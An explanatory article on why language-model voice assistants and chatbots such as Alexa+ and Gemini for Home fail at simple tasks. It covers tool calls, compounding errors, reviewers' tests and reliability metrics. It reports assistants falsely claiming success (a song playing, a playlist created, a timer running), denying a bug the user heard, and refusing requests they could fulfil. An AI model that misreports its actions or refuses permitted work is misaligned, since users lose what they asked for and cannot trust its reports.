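# Why consumer chatbots and voice assistants fail at basic tasks and produce unsafe content

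## What these products are made of

Consumer AI assistants are products that take requests and reply in ordinary language, in writing or aloud. They include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, talking toys, and companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer conversation with an invented character. Most now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. A general-purpose model is one that its developer has trained for many uses and that a company then builds a particular product on.

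The product layer is everything the company adds around the model. It usually includes written instructions, web search, a memory of earlier conversations, controls for lamps and alarms, filters against harmful content, and the app or speaker people use to reach it. The model and the layer can come from different firms. When Amazon introduced Alexa+, the current version of its assistant, in early 2025, it said the system picks a model for each request from a range that includes Amazon's Nova models and Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. The customer hears only one voice and cannot tell which component caused a bad answer. These products converse fluently about almost anything, but some fail at tasks as small as setting a reminder, and some have given dangerous advice.

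### From fixed commands to language models

Voice assistants began with a different design. Amazon launched Alexa in November 2014 with 13 skills, or things the assistant could do, and outside developers soon added more. For each skill, they wrote an intent schema, which listed the requests the skill could serve, with slots for details such as a time or a city. Amazon's *5 Years of Building for Voice with the Alexa Skills Kit* (2020) includes an early example. The assistant matched the user's words to an entry on the list, filled the slots and ran ordinary code, so a recognised command did the same thing every time. If nothing matched, the assistant apologised. Alexa had more than 100,000 skills by November 2019, according to King's *Alexa, Happy Birthday! 5 Developers Reflect on Voice for Alexa’s 5th Birthday* (2019), but each skill could still handle only requests that someone had foreseen.

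Unlike early voice assistants, ChatGPT could talk about nearly any subject when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, but it could do nothing outside the chat window. OpenAI has since added search, speech and tools, while Amazon has rebuilt Alexa around language models. Hively (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that by October 2026 the new version, Alexa+, came free with Amazon's Prime membership on Echo speakers, tablets, a phone app and the web. People can now type or speak to either product, and the same kind of model produces the reply.

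OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and later passed a billion, CTV News reported. By autumn the company put the figure at 1.2 billion, including 250 million who used ChatGPT's voice features, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, without relying on company figures. They found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so every day. About a third had a smart speaker, and one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. ChatGPT reached 44% of adults, Gemini 24% and Character.ai 3%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*. The overall share using chatbots was about a third in 2024, but Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now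 use AI chatbots* notes that the earlier question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard of chatbots.

### How a model produces text

A language model produces its reply one piece at a time. The pieces are tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. At each step the model takes in the context, meaning all the text in front of it at that moment, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply w₁, …, wₙ, given a starting context c, is therefore a product:

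P(w₁, …, wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, and that includes any early mistake.

Sampling means picking the next token partly at random. In an invented example, the reply so far is "I'll remind you at", and the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.92, "8" a probability of 0.07 and "nine" a probability of 0.01. Software that always picked the most likely token would write "eight" every time, but sampling in proportion to the probabilities would produce "nine" about once in a hundred replies. Companies accept some randomness because always picking the most likely token tends to give flat, repetitive prose. They control the randomness with a setting called the temperature, T. If the model's raw score for token i is zᵢ, the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), so a low temperature concentrates the choice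 on the top candidates and a high one spreads it out.

The same request can therefore get different replies. Amazon's engineers counted this among the main problems in building Alexa+, writing that language models "often give different answers to the same questions". That can be acceptable in some chats but is a problem in software that controls devices in a home. Turning the temperature down helps only partly, because "Wake me at eight" and "alarm for eight, please" are different contexts, and the model computes different probabilities from them even when its word choice involves no randomness.

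Training stores a model's general knowledge in a large set of numbers that do not change during a conversation. The time of day, this morning's news and what the user said last week reach the model only if the product layer puts them into the context, which has a maximum length. Grounding means supplying retrieved documents or live data for the model to answer from. In most products the context begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the user normally never sees. A system prompt might give the assistant a name and a tone, rule out certain subjects and list the available tools. It is text like the rest of the context, and it makes some replies much more likely and others much less likely, but the model may not follow it as reliably as a computer executes a line of code.

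A model by itself can only produce text, so products use tool calls to turn that text into action. The company describes the available tools, and the format for calling them, in the model's context. When the model's output follows that format, other software intercepts it and carries out the call. A single user request may take several calls in a row, such as one to book a table and another to text a friend the time.

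### One request, from speech to reply

Suppose that somebody in a kitchen says "remind me to take my tablets at eight" to a smart speaker.

The speaker first has to detect that a request is meant for it, usually from a wake word such as "Alexa". Speech recognition, often a separate model, then turns the sound into text. It may get a word wrong because of noise from a tap or a television, treat a pause as the end of the request and cut off "at eight", or pick up a second person's voice. In many designs, the language model receives only the transcript, and a wrong transcript can look as plausible as a right one.

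Next, the product layer assembles the context. It includes the system prompt, the current time, the list of tools, and perhaps an instruction to keep spoken replies short. That instruction suits most requests, but here it may make the model less likely to check which eight o'clock the user means. Memory may supply a note that this user takes medicine in the morning. That note could be out of date or belong to someone else in the household, or the memory search could fail to retrieve it.

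The model then has to choose a tool. A typical smart speaker has tools for reminders, alarms, timers, calendars and shopping lists, and several of these loosely fit the request. If the model chooses an alarm, the speaker will ring at eight without mentioning the tablets. The model may also call no tool and only write a friendly sentence about the importance of taking medicine on time.

If the model does choose the reminder tool, it might call `create_reminder(text="take tablets", time="08:00", repeat="none")`. The call is correctly formed, and the reminder service will accept it. But the reminder will be twelve hours late if the user spoke at seven in the evening and meant eight that evening, and it will go off only once even if the user takes the tablets every day. The reminder can also fail for reasons outside the model, because the service may be down or may save the reminder to a phone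 that is switched off.

These products run a safety check at some point, and many run one at several points. The check is usually a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages or replies as harmful or as signs of a crisis. The classifier might flag a harmless request for a reminder to take tablets, so that the user gets a helpline number instead of the reminder. It might also miss a message that should have stopped the conversation. A question about how many tablets a person can take at once, for example, may not be harmless.

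Finally, the result of the tool call returns to the context, the model writes a confirmation, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The model might naturally write "Okay, I'll remind you at eight" after a successful call, but it can also write this when the call failed or was never made. The confirmation also sounds the same whether the reminder is set for the morning or the evening. The user may not discover the mistake until after they have missed their tablets.

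### Capability, reliability and safety

A product can go through all those steps correctly in a demonstration and still be a poor product to depend on. Capability is what a system can do on at least some attempts. Reliability is how consistently it does the same thing across repeated attempts, rewordings and ordinary faults such as a weak network connection. A consumer product is safe if its replies and actions don't cause serious harm to the user or other people. A product can have any one of these properties without the other two.

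A chatbot has capability but little reliability or safety if it sometimes explains correctly how two medicines interact, sometimes gets the interaction backwards, and recommends a dose to anyone who asks. A voice-controlled oven that recognises only the words "oven on" and obeys them every time, even from a three-year-old, is reliable but has little capability or safety. A story-telling toy may be safe because its filters are very strict, but children will soon stop using it if it refuses half of all harmless requests, a different half each day, and answers the rest with dull stories.

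These properties also need different kinds of evidence. One success is enough to establish a capability. Establishing reliability takes many attempts at the same task, so researchers use measures such as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Safety is harder still to establish, because risky conversations are rare and an ordinary sample may contain none. How much the properties depend on one another varies with the task. A reminder that fails to sound is a reliability problem if it was for watering the plants, but it becomes a safety problem if it was for taking heart medicine.

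### Where the evidence comes from

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Most public evidence about consumer assistants includes some of the failures but not the attempts, so very different failure rates could fit the same evidence. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a fault that harmed one user in ten million each week would harm 120 people a week, enough for regular news stories and lawsuits. A fault a hundred times as common would harm 12,000 people a week, and the news coverage might look much the same.

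Press reviewers try a product for days or weeks, often in one home, on whatever version is current. They show well how it behaves in ordinary use, but they choose the tasks, and failures make more interesting stories than routine successes. People who post complaints are self-selected and can report only the problems they noticed, so their complaints leave out wrong answers they believed.

Lawsuits often contain the most detail, because plaintiffs can quote long private conversations. But families and their lawyers sue where the harm is grave, and they quote the passages that help their case. Their claims remain allegations unless a court upholds them, and the company may dispute both the facts and the cause. Catalogues of incidents have the same limits. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page lists events from lawsuits and the press, mostly with "allegedly" or "reportedly" in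 the title, and gives the number of reports filed under each. Its entry on the school shooting of February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, has 45 reports. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account over chats about gun violence but did not alert the police; the company said the chats had not shown a credible and imminent threat. Another entry, on a user's fatal fall that reports linked to a Meta chatbot persona, has one report. These counts depend on press attention and the habits of the people who submit reports, so they don't measure how often a product does harm.

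Auditors measure a failure rate by giving a product a fixed set of prompts and counting the bad replies. That rate applies to those prompts and that version of the product. Auditors who are looking for danger write prompts that are likely to produce unsafe replies, so their percentages do not describe an average conversation. Some also send prompts straight to the model through a programming interface, without the system prompt and filters that a customer's version would have.

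The companies have the logs, so they are best placed to count both failures and attempts, but they also decide what to publish. OpenAI's Adam Fry said in the autumn of 2026 that ChatGPT handled about one search-like query for every five that Google handled, but Free Press Journal noted that the company gave no source, period or region for the Google figure. The analytics firm Ahrefs put the ratio at about 12%, using data from mid-2025. Even the number of users is uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which explains that users were counted by login or, if they had no account, by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked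 Meta’s Muse* that Amazon had announced more than 400 million users in a year for Alexa for Shopping. That is a yearly total for a shopping assistant, and it doesn't measure how many people speak to Alexa+ at home or how often it does what they ask.

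## From a spoken command to an action in the home

After Amazon and Google rebuilt their voice assistants around language models, the assistants became better at conversation but worse at some of their old tasks. Smart home reviewer Jennifer Pattison Tuohy described both changes in The Verge's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025). Alexa+ responded to "I want it dimmer in here and warmer" by adjusting the lights and the thermostat. It also made it much easier to set up a routine, a series of device actions triggered by one command. But it could not reliably run the routine that made Tuohy's coffee, and it gave a different explanation almost every time. The old Alexa required exact wording, but when people used it, their lights generally came on.

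### Matching a template

Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told The Verge that the older assistants were "template matchers". A keyword such as "play radio" opened a slot for a station name. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that engineers had separately programmed Alexa to set timers, play Spotify songs and control lamps. Roose's August 2025 review also appeared in The Star as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025).

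This design failed often, but it failed consistently, so users could learn what worked. If a phrase didn't match, they tried others until one did, then kept using it. Rausch said that longtime customers had learned to "speak Alexa". By the time Alexa+ arrived, these customers were mostly giving the old assistant commands it could handle, so it seemed more reliable to them than it would have to a new user. Small children never learned to adapt their speech this way. Daniel Wroclawski wrote in Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) that the old Alexa regularly had trouble with a five-year-old's pauses, "ums" and repeated words, while Alexa+ understood the same child almost every time.

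### Composing a function call

Without a list of approved phrases, a language model has to turn whatever the person said into a tool call that the receiving software will accept. Amazon engineer Luu Tran and product lead Sai Rupanagudi explained at the company's 2025 re:Invent conference how Alexa+ does this. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* includes a machine transcript of their session.

In their example, the owner of a golden retriever called Daisy says "let me know when Daisy doesn't get fed by noon". The model first has to choose an "expert", Amazon's name for a group of tools that handles one kind of job. Notifications, reminders and calendars all look plausible. Tran thought this was probably the hardest and most important choice, because the later steps can rarely make up for a wrong one. The model then picks one of the expert's functions, works out which parameters it needs, and finds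 a value for each: the time, the condition to watch for, how often to check, whom to notify and what the message should be. Other software then executes the call.

An assistant can get any one of these choices wrong and the others right. Google's help page for Gemini for Home, its replacement for Google Assistant on speakers and displays, gave the example of a user who asked for an alarm at 5 p.m. and got one at 5 a.m., according to The Hans India's *Google Insists Gemini Home Rollout Is Smooth*. The assistant chose the right function but filled in one wrong value. In its release notes for March 2026, Google (2026) listed fixes for commands that reached the wrong devices. "Turn off the kitchen" would now affect only the lights, "turn off all lights" would affect only the current home for people who have more than one, and a lamp named "Table Glow" would count as a light even without "light"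 in its name.

Riedl thought the format of the call was another source of mistakes. The model must get the syntax exactly right while keeping the whole sequence in memory, whereas the old software only had to wait for a keyword. Sampling adds to the problem because the model can choose differently on another day when given the same words.

The same freedom makes the new assistants worth having. Panos Panay, the head of Amazon's devices business, gave the example of a kitchen timer in an interview for *With Alexa Plus, Amazon finally reinvents its best product* (Tuohy, 2025). A cook can now say "I'm cooking a turkey", and Alexa+ will offer a timer suited to the size of the bird. The model has to estimate the cooking time, which the old timer never had to do.

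### How small errors add up

Tran told the audience that errors compound in a system with many steps. Suppose a command takes five steps, and each goes right 99% of the time when the steps before it have gone right. The chance that the whole command succeeds is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

Someone who gives 20 commands a day should then expect 20 × 0.049 ≈ 0.98 failures, or about one a day. Those 20 commands contain 100 steps, so the chance of a day with no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%.

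| Accuracy of each step | Two-step command succeeds | Five-step command succeeds | Expected failures in 20 five-step commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.3% | 77.4% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.1 |

The percentages are illustrative, since Tran and Rupanagudi gave no measured error rates. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a product can catch some mistakes with questions such as which lamp the user meant. Still, the arithmetic shows why an assistant can look excellent to engineers who check one step at a time and poor to the family that uses it. For this user to see only one failure a month, each step could fail at most about once in 3,000 tries.

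A command that combines several requests has more steps that can fail. In May 2026 Google said people could ask Gemini in a single sentence to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a 20-minute timer and start a podcast. If each of those four actions took five steps, and each step worked 99% of the time, all four actions would succeed about 82% of the time. One reviewer at Android Authority found that Gemini carried out multi-part commands correctly about half the time. When the reviewer asked it to turn off a light and give the weather forecast, it refused to give the forecast.

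### What went wrong inside Alexa+

Somebody who says "it looks dark in here" probably wants a lamp on. Rupanagudi said that a language model might infer from this that it should turn on a light, then try to switch on a lamp that the home doesn't have. Tran described the same fault with music, where a model might invent 67 speakers in a home with five and send the song to one that doesn't exist. The model produces plausible text, and a "living room lamp" is plausible in almost any home. The obvious fix is to list the home's real devices in the model's context.

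That fix also caused problems. A list of lamps helps with "turn on the lights", but Tran said it lowered accuracy when somebody asked for music. Examples had a similar effect. At first, showing the model sample requests with the correct function calls helped. The team then added another example for each new bug, and eventually accuracy fell. Some examples contradicted others, some tied the model too closely to a single case, and the added text made the model more likely to miss important information. Even telling the model to use the "create reminder" function for creating reminders did harm, because the name already made that clear. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon. The engineers ended up removing many of the examples.

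In the old Alexa, an engineer could add a template for lamps without changing the code for music. In Alexa+, many kinds of request share a model and much of a prompt, so a fix for one kind can accidentally break a command of another kind that customers already use.

### Speed, consistency and conversation

People expect a lamp to come on almost at once. Rausch told Roose that in an early internal demonstration, Alexa+ took more than 30 seconds to play a song. Tran said that the models took at least hundreds of times longer to produce output than to process input. A model can process all the words it receives at the same time, but it has to generate its own tokens one after another.

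Developers can sometimes make a model more accurate by having it write out its reasoning before it acts, a technique called chain of thought. Tran found it useful, especially for tracking down bugs, but users have to wait while the model writes. Amazon therefore turned it off in the version customers use.

The order of the text in the prompt created a similar conflict. When many requests begin with the same text, the system can process that text once and reuse the result, so the fastest arrangement puts the unchanging text first and the changing text last. But models give somewhat more weight to what comes last, so moving a passage to save time may change what the assistant does.

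Tran said that Alexa+ became "more and more robotic" as the team tuned it to be efficient and accurate. The engineers then allowed more variation again. They wanted "turn on the lights" to have the same result every time, while "I'm bored" could bring an offer of music one day and a return to an earlier chat about holidays the next. Riedl said that nobody has really worked out how to train a language model to know when to be precise and when to allow randomness. A company could suppress the randomness altogether, but the assistant would then be duller to talk to and worse at telling bedtime stories.

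Dhruv Jain, who studies home assistants at the University of Michigan, told The Verge that the new technology will never be as accurate at simple commands as the old. For Jain, the question is whether it can become accurate enough for its wider abilities to make up the difference. Roose was more hopeful. He blamed the difficulty of joining generative AI to older systems, which companies would need time to work out. Amazon's account partly supports both views. The randomness comes from the model itself, but the half-minute wait for a song and the list of lamps included in a request for music came from how engineers had built the product around the model, which they could change.

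### Shorter paths for simple commands

Many of Amazon's remedies give the model fewer decisions to make. The team stopped sending the model information that a request didn't need, and merged sequences of small functions into single larger ones. To start a playlist, for example, a model might have to find the speaker, open the music account, search for the playlist and begin playback, with a separate call for each. With a single function, the model supplies only the name of the playlist and the room, and ordinary code does the rest. Tran called this by far the most effective way of making Alexa+ faster, because every extra call to the model takes time. It should also make the assistant more accurate. If engineers cut five steps to two, and each still goes right 99% of the time, the success rate rises from 95.1% to 98.0%.

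In another remedy, a small, fast model guesses what the user wants while a larger, slower one works on the same request. The system starts acting on the guess, which saves time if the larger model agrees. If it disagrees, the system drops the guess and follows the larger model. Tran warned that engineers should do this only with actions that are harmless when wrong or that the system can undo. Looking up a song early does no harm, but unlocking a door early might let somebody in.

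Tran said a language model is "kind of overkill" for "Alexa, stop". People say the phrase constantly, with little variation, and want it to work immediately. Software that recognises it directly avoids the whole chain of choices.

Home Assistant, an open-source program that people run on their own hardware to control their homes, extends the idea to ordinary device commands. Its voice assistant can compare a sentence with stored templates and pass it to a language model only if nothing matches. A template then handles "turn on the kitchen lights", and the language model handles "it's gloomy in here". AI is optional throughout, and Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) stresses that owners control how and when they use it. Templates still require the owner to name devices as the software expects, and a sentence may match a template when the speaker meant something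 else. But if templates reliably handled 16 of the 20 daily commands in the earlier example, and the other four went through the five-step chain, the household would see a failure about every five days instead of every day.

Google also divides the work between two systems. As of December 2025, a tightly constrained version of Gemini handled commands in the home, and a more powerful system, Gemini Live, handled open conversation. Anish Kattukaran, the head of product for Google Home, told The Verge that Google wanted Gemini Live to run everything eventually.

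A restricted path would sometimes help in the middle of a conversation too. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, David Pogue, writing as pogueman, describes asking Alexa+ to find a plumber in the summer of 2026. Alexa+ asked how soon, and the screen offered four answers, including "ASAP". When Pogue said "ASAP", Alexa+ replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." The software only needed to decide which of the four answers it had heard, but it apparently treated the word as open conversation.

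### Alexa+ after the launch

Before Alexa+ launched, Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, said that "hallucinations have to be close to zero", according to The Decoder's *Amazon's LLM-powered Alexa faces generative AI's common reliability challenges*. When Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, Panay told Tuohy that the company would not release a feature "unless we know it's 100 percent going to get you there". He also conceded that there is always some risk.

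Early reviews were mixed. In July 2025, a reporter for Fortune (2025) had trouble playing Spotify without naming the exact device. In August, Roose liked the new voices and could set three kitchen timers with one sentence. But Alexa+ ignored Roose's request to cancel an alarm, which the old Alexa had done hundreds of times without trouble. Rausch admitted there were "some edges to sand", and Roose went back to the old Alexa. 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri* treated Roose's review as a point in favour of Apple's decision to hold back its own upgrade.

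Consumer Reports judged Alexa+ more favourably after Wroclawski had used it at home from October. Wroclawski could say "turn on the light over the sink" without knowing the lamp's official name, and a remark about damp in the bathroom started the extractor fan. Wroclawski could also set up a routine by voice to turn on the backyard lights if a camera detected motion at night. Alexa+ had some odd faults. For weeks it failed to recognise a motorised kitchen curtain that Siri operated flawlessly, and then one day it began to recognise the curtain.

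The two reviewers asked for different things, which helps explain why this account differs from Tuohy's trouble with the coffee machine. Wroclawski mostly praised how Alexa+ handled free phrasing and new routines, where the old Alexa had been weakest. Tuohy wanted an existing routine to work the same way every morning, which the old Alexa did well. Wroclawski was also comparing Alexa+ with an assistant that had grown so buggy that the reviewer had started moving the house to other systems. Despite the missed coffee, Tuohy made Alexa+ the smart home software pick of the year.

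Amazon completed the US launch in early 2026. About a month later, 9to5Mac reported on another critical review, WIRED's *Why Is Alexa+ So Bad?* (Rogers, 2026). Rogers had kept an Echo Show 15, Amazon's large wall-mounted display, in the kitchen for a month. Rogers was enthusiastic at first but summed up the experience as "Things have not gone well."

In Pogue's larger test, Alexa+ got about half of 135 tasks right. Calendar requests worked flawlessly, and ordering a car by voice impressed Pogue. Music requests failed at first. When asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five", Alexa+ played a different jazz recording, then another, then nothing. After hours of troubleshooting, Pogue found that Alexa+ had registered the linked Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for individual songs. Amazon replied that Pogue's description "does not reflect the experience most customers are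 having", and said it had begun to fix several of the bugs.

One reviewer's score can't show how often Alexa+ fails in ordinary use, and many of Pogue's tasks were more ambitious than setting a timer. But the tasks are a fair test of Panay's promise, because Pogue took many of them from Amazon's own page of things to try. Alexa+ failed four times, on different days, to produce the podcast episode the page offered. When Pogue asked for a personalised song, it said it didn't support creating one. Random variation in a model's output doesn't explain why Amazon advertised features that did not work at all.

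On 5 October 2026, *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out* (McNeal, 2026) reported users' complaints that Alexa would get stuck repeating "la" for several minutes. A day later, PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát* reported that Amazon had confirmed the bug, said it affected few Alexa+ users, and was already rolling out a fix. The cause remained unclear. Language models can get caught in loops because each repetition enters the context and can make another more likely, but a fault in the speech software might sound the same.

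### Gemini for Home

The complaints about Google's speakers began before Gemini reached them. Android Authority's *Forget Gemini, Google Home users just want the basics to work again* (3 November 2025) reported, weeks into the changeover, that complaints about basic tasks had filled the Google Home forum on Reddit for most of the year. Google had also removed features from Assistant in 2024 and 2025, and some users suspected that it had weakened Assistant to push them towards Gemini. Users were already unhappy with Assistant, so the language model can't be blamed for everything they found wrong in 2026.

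Some of the later faults may have had little to do with language. A writer at Android Authority who gave 10 to 15 commands a day estimated that the nearest speaker answered only two or three of them. Sometimes several speakers listened and none replied. Choosing which speaker should respond is separate from interpreting the command, so a better language model would not necessarily improve it.

By August 2026 Google had a new speaker on sale, which Doud (2026), in *Google Home Speaker Review*, called "solid, dependable, and slow". That month it also released fixes for Spotify requests, broadcast messages and lighting. According to TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’*, users were unimpressed because faults they had reported long before were still there. *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* (Morgan, 2026) also reported this discontent.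 ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* listed complaints about alarms, automations and device controls. Some users said Gemini was inconsistent at tasks Google Assistant had done reliably.

Users' opinions of Gemini for Home improved in November. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that an update on the 12th made timers and alarms faster and reduced unhelpful refusals. Gemini could now also ask a follow-up question when several devices matched a request, where before it might have guessed. On the 23rd, *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) described a Reddit user who had put off the upgrade, expected it to be horrible and found that the lights responded quickly. Another user said an update aimed at response times had taken the speakers from "unusable to usable". Brady Snyder,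 who also writes for Android Authority, noticed the same improvement with timers and lights. On the 25th, Google confirmed it had finished releasing the speed improvements to its early-access users, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026).

The speed gain is believable, since several people noticed it soon after an update meant to produce it. The evidence on reliability is much weaker. A forum discussion that opens with praise tends to attract other satisfied users, and even this one drew complaints about mistakes and inconsistency. Google was also still fixing basic problems. Until the 25 November update, Gemini sometimes lost track when someone turned off the living room lights and shortly afterwards asked to have them turned back on. Users can't keep the old assistant for long, because Google plans to retire it from home devices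 on 2 August 2027.

### False reports of success and failure

A failed command does more damage when the assistant says that it worked. During the 23 seconds of silence after the third request for "Take Five", Pogue asked whether Alexa+ had crashed. It replied that the song should be playing. Later it claimed to have created a playlist of Broadway opening numbers, but then it played a finale. It had not created the playlist, because Alexa+ can do so only on Amazon Music and Pogue was using Spotify. Google's update of 12 November fixed rare cases in which Gemini had not actually set a sleep timer to stop music after a chosen time, a failure that a user who had fallen asleep would not have noticed.

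The simplest case is a chatbot whose voice mode has no timer. If a user asks it to time an egg, it may say that the timer is running. In the text the model learned from, people who ask for a timer are usually told yes, so the model is likely to say yes even when it has no tool for setting one. Nothing is tracking the time, because the model computes only while it is producing a reply. If the user asks two minutes later how long is left, the model can work out the answer only if the context includes the times of the messages. Otherwise it may still say "about four minutes", because that question usually gets that kind of answer. A timer tool solves the problem only if the model calls it. Google said in November 2026 that Gemini Live would be able to set timers without ending a conversation.

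Assistants also refuse requests they can carry out. According to Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026), one user asked Gemini for Home to play white noise, and it replied that it could only broadcast messages. After some encouragement, it played the noise. The model may have picked the broadcast tool first and then generated a refusal consistent with that choice, until the user's objection gave it new context. Another of Google's November fixes addressed an error in which Gemini wrongly replied that nothing was playing when asked to stop the music.

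*Alexa se atasca repitiendo «la, la, la» durante minutos* (Luis A., 2026) reports that Alexa denied anything had happened after the "la" episodes. If the repetition arose in the speech software, the model's written record of the conversation may not have included it. The denial would then have been consistent with everything in the model's context, but wrong about what the user had just heard.

The product layer can prevent many of these reports because it can record which calls ran and what they returned. It can build the words "timer set for ten minutes" directly from the timer service's reply, or block any claim of success until that reply arrives. Such confirmations are dull, and they depend on each connected service reporting its failures clearly. A message saying that Spotify song requests required a paid account would have saved Pogue hours of troubleshooting.

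## How reliability is measured over repeated attempts

Researchers have measured reliability by repeatedly giving the same tasks to the kind of language model that runs consumer products, though most were office and research tasks. They usually test an agent, which is a model that can call tools over a series of steps.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two scores describe the result of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

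pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. With a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k is the more useful measure for a programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep the one that works, while pass^k is more relevant to someone who relies on an alarm to get to work.

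Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers run a task n times and count c successes. They could raise c/n to the power k, but that gives too high a figure on average. The standard estimator considers every possible group of k trials among the n and finds the share that contains only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. If an agent succeeds in four of five trials, there are C(5, 3) = 10 groups of three trials, and C(4, 3) = 4 of them contain no failure. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 0.4, whereas (4/5)³ would give 0.51. The matching estimator for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Researchers calculate the score for each task and then average over tasks, because an average success rate does not show whether the failures fall on a few tasks or on all of them.

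*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) applied these scores to agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. One strong agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for roughly four tasks in ten, and a single attempt at each task would not have shown which ones.

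### Two products that both score 80%

Suppose product A always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while product B has an 80% chance of success on every task. If each task were tried only once, both would score about 80%.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

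Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the product's probability of success on a task. A task contributes 1 if the product always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the product succeeds half the time. Each task contributes 1 for product A and (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 for product B.

After a few weeks, the owner of product A knows which requests to avoid. The owner of product B can get almost anything done by trying again, but has to check that each important request worked. Which is better depends on the job. For an alarm, most people would want A, provided it can set alarms.

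A product that never works gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the success rate. The score also tends to be too high when researchers run few trials, because chance tends to push the observed success rate away from 50%. With n trials, the expected score for a task is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n. With five trials per task, product B would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

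### The Princeton study

Outcome consistency comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge systems, and used what they found to define four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when nothing has changed? | Outcomes; kinds of action; order of actions; use of time and money |
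| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Tool faults; altered data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence indicate when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how bad is the result? | Compliance; severity of harm |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, injected faults into tool calls and changed details such as date formats. A robustness score is the success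 rate after a change divided by the original rate, capped at 1, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to pick the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order.

Rewording caused more trouble than technical faults did, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a research question can lead to a completely different web search. The good results on faults are less convincing because, in the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. With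 faults in 20% of calls, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in an error the agent had to handle.

Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. On GAIA, however, they had not become noticeably better at giving lower confidence to the tasks they would fail. A chatbot that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its user still can't tell which answers to check.

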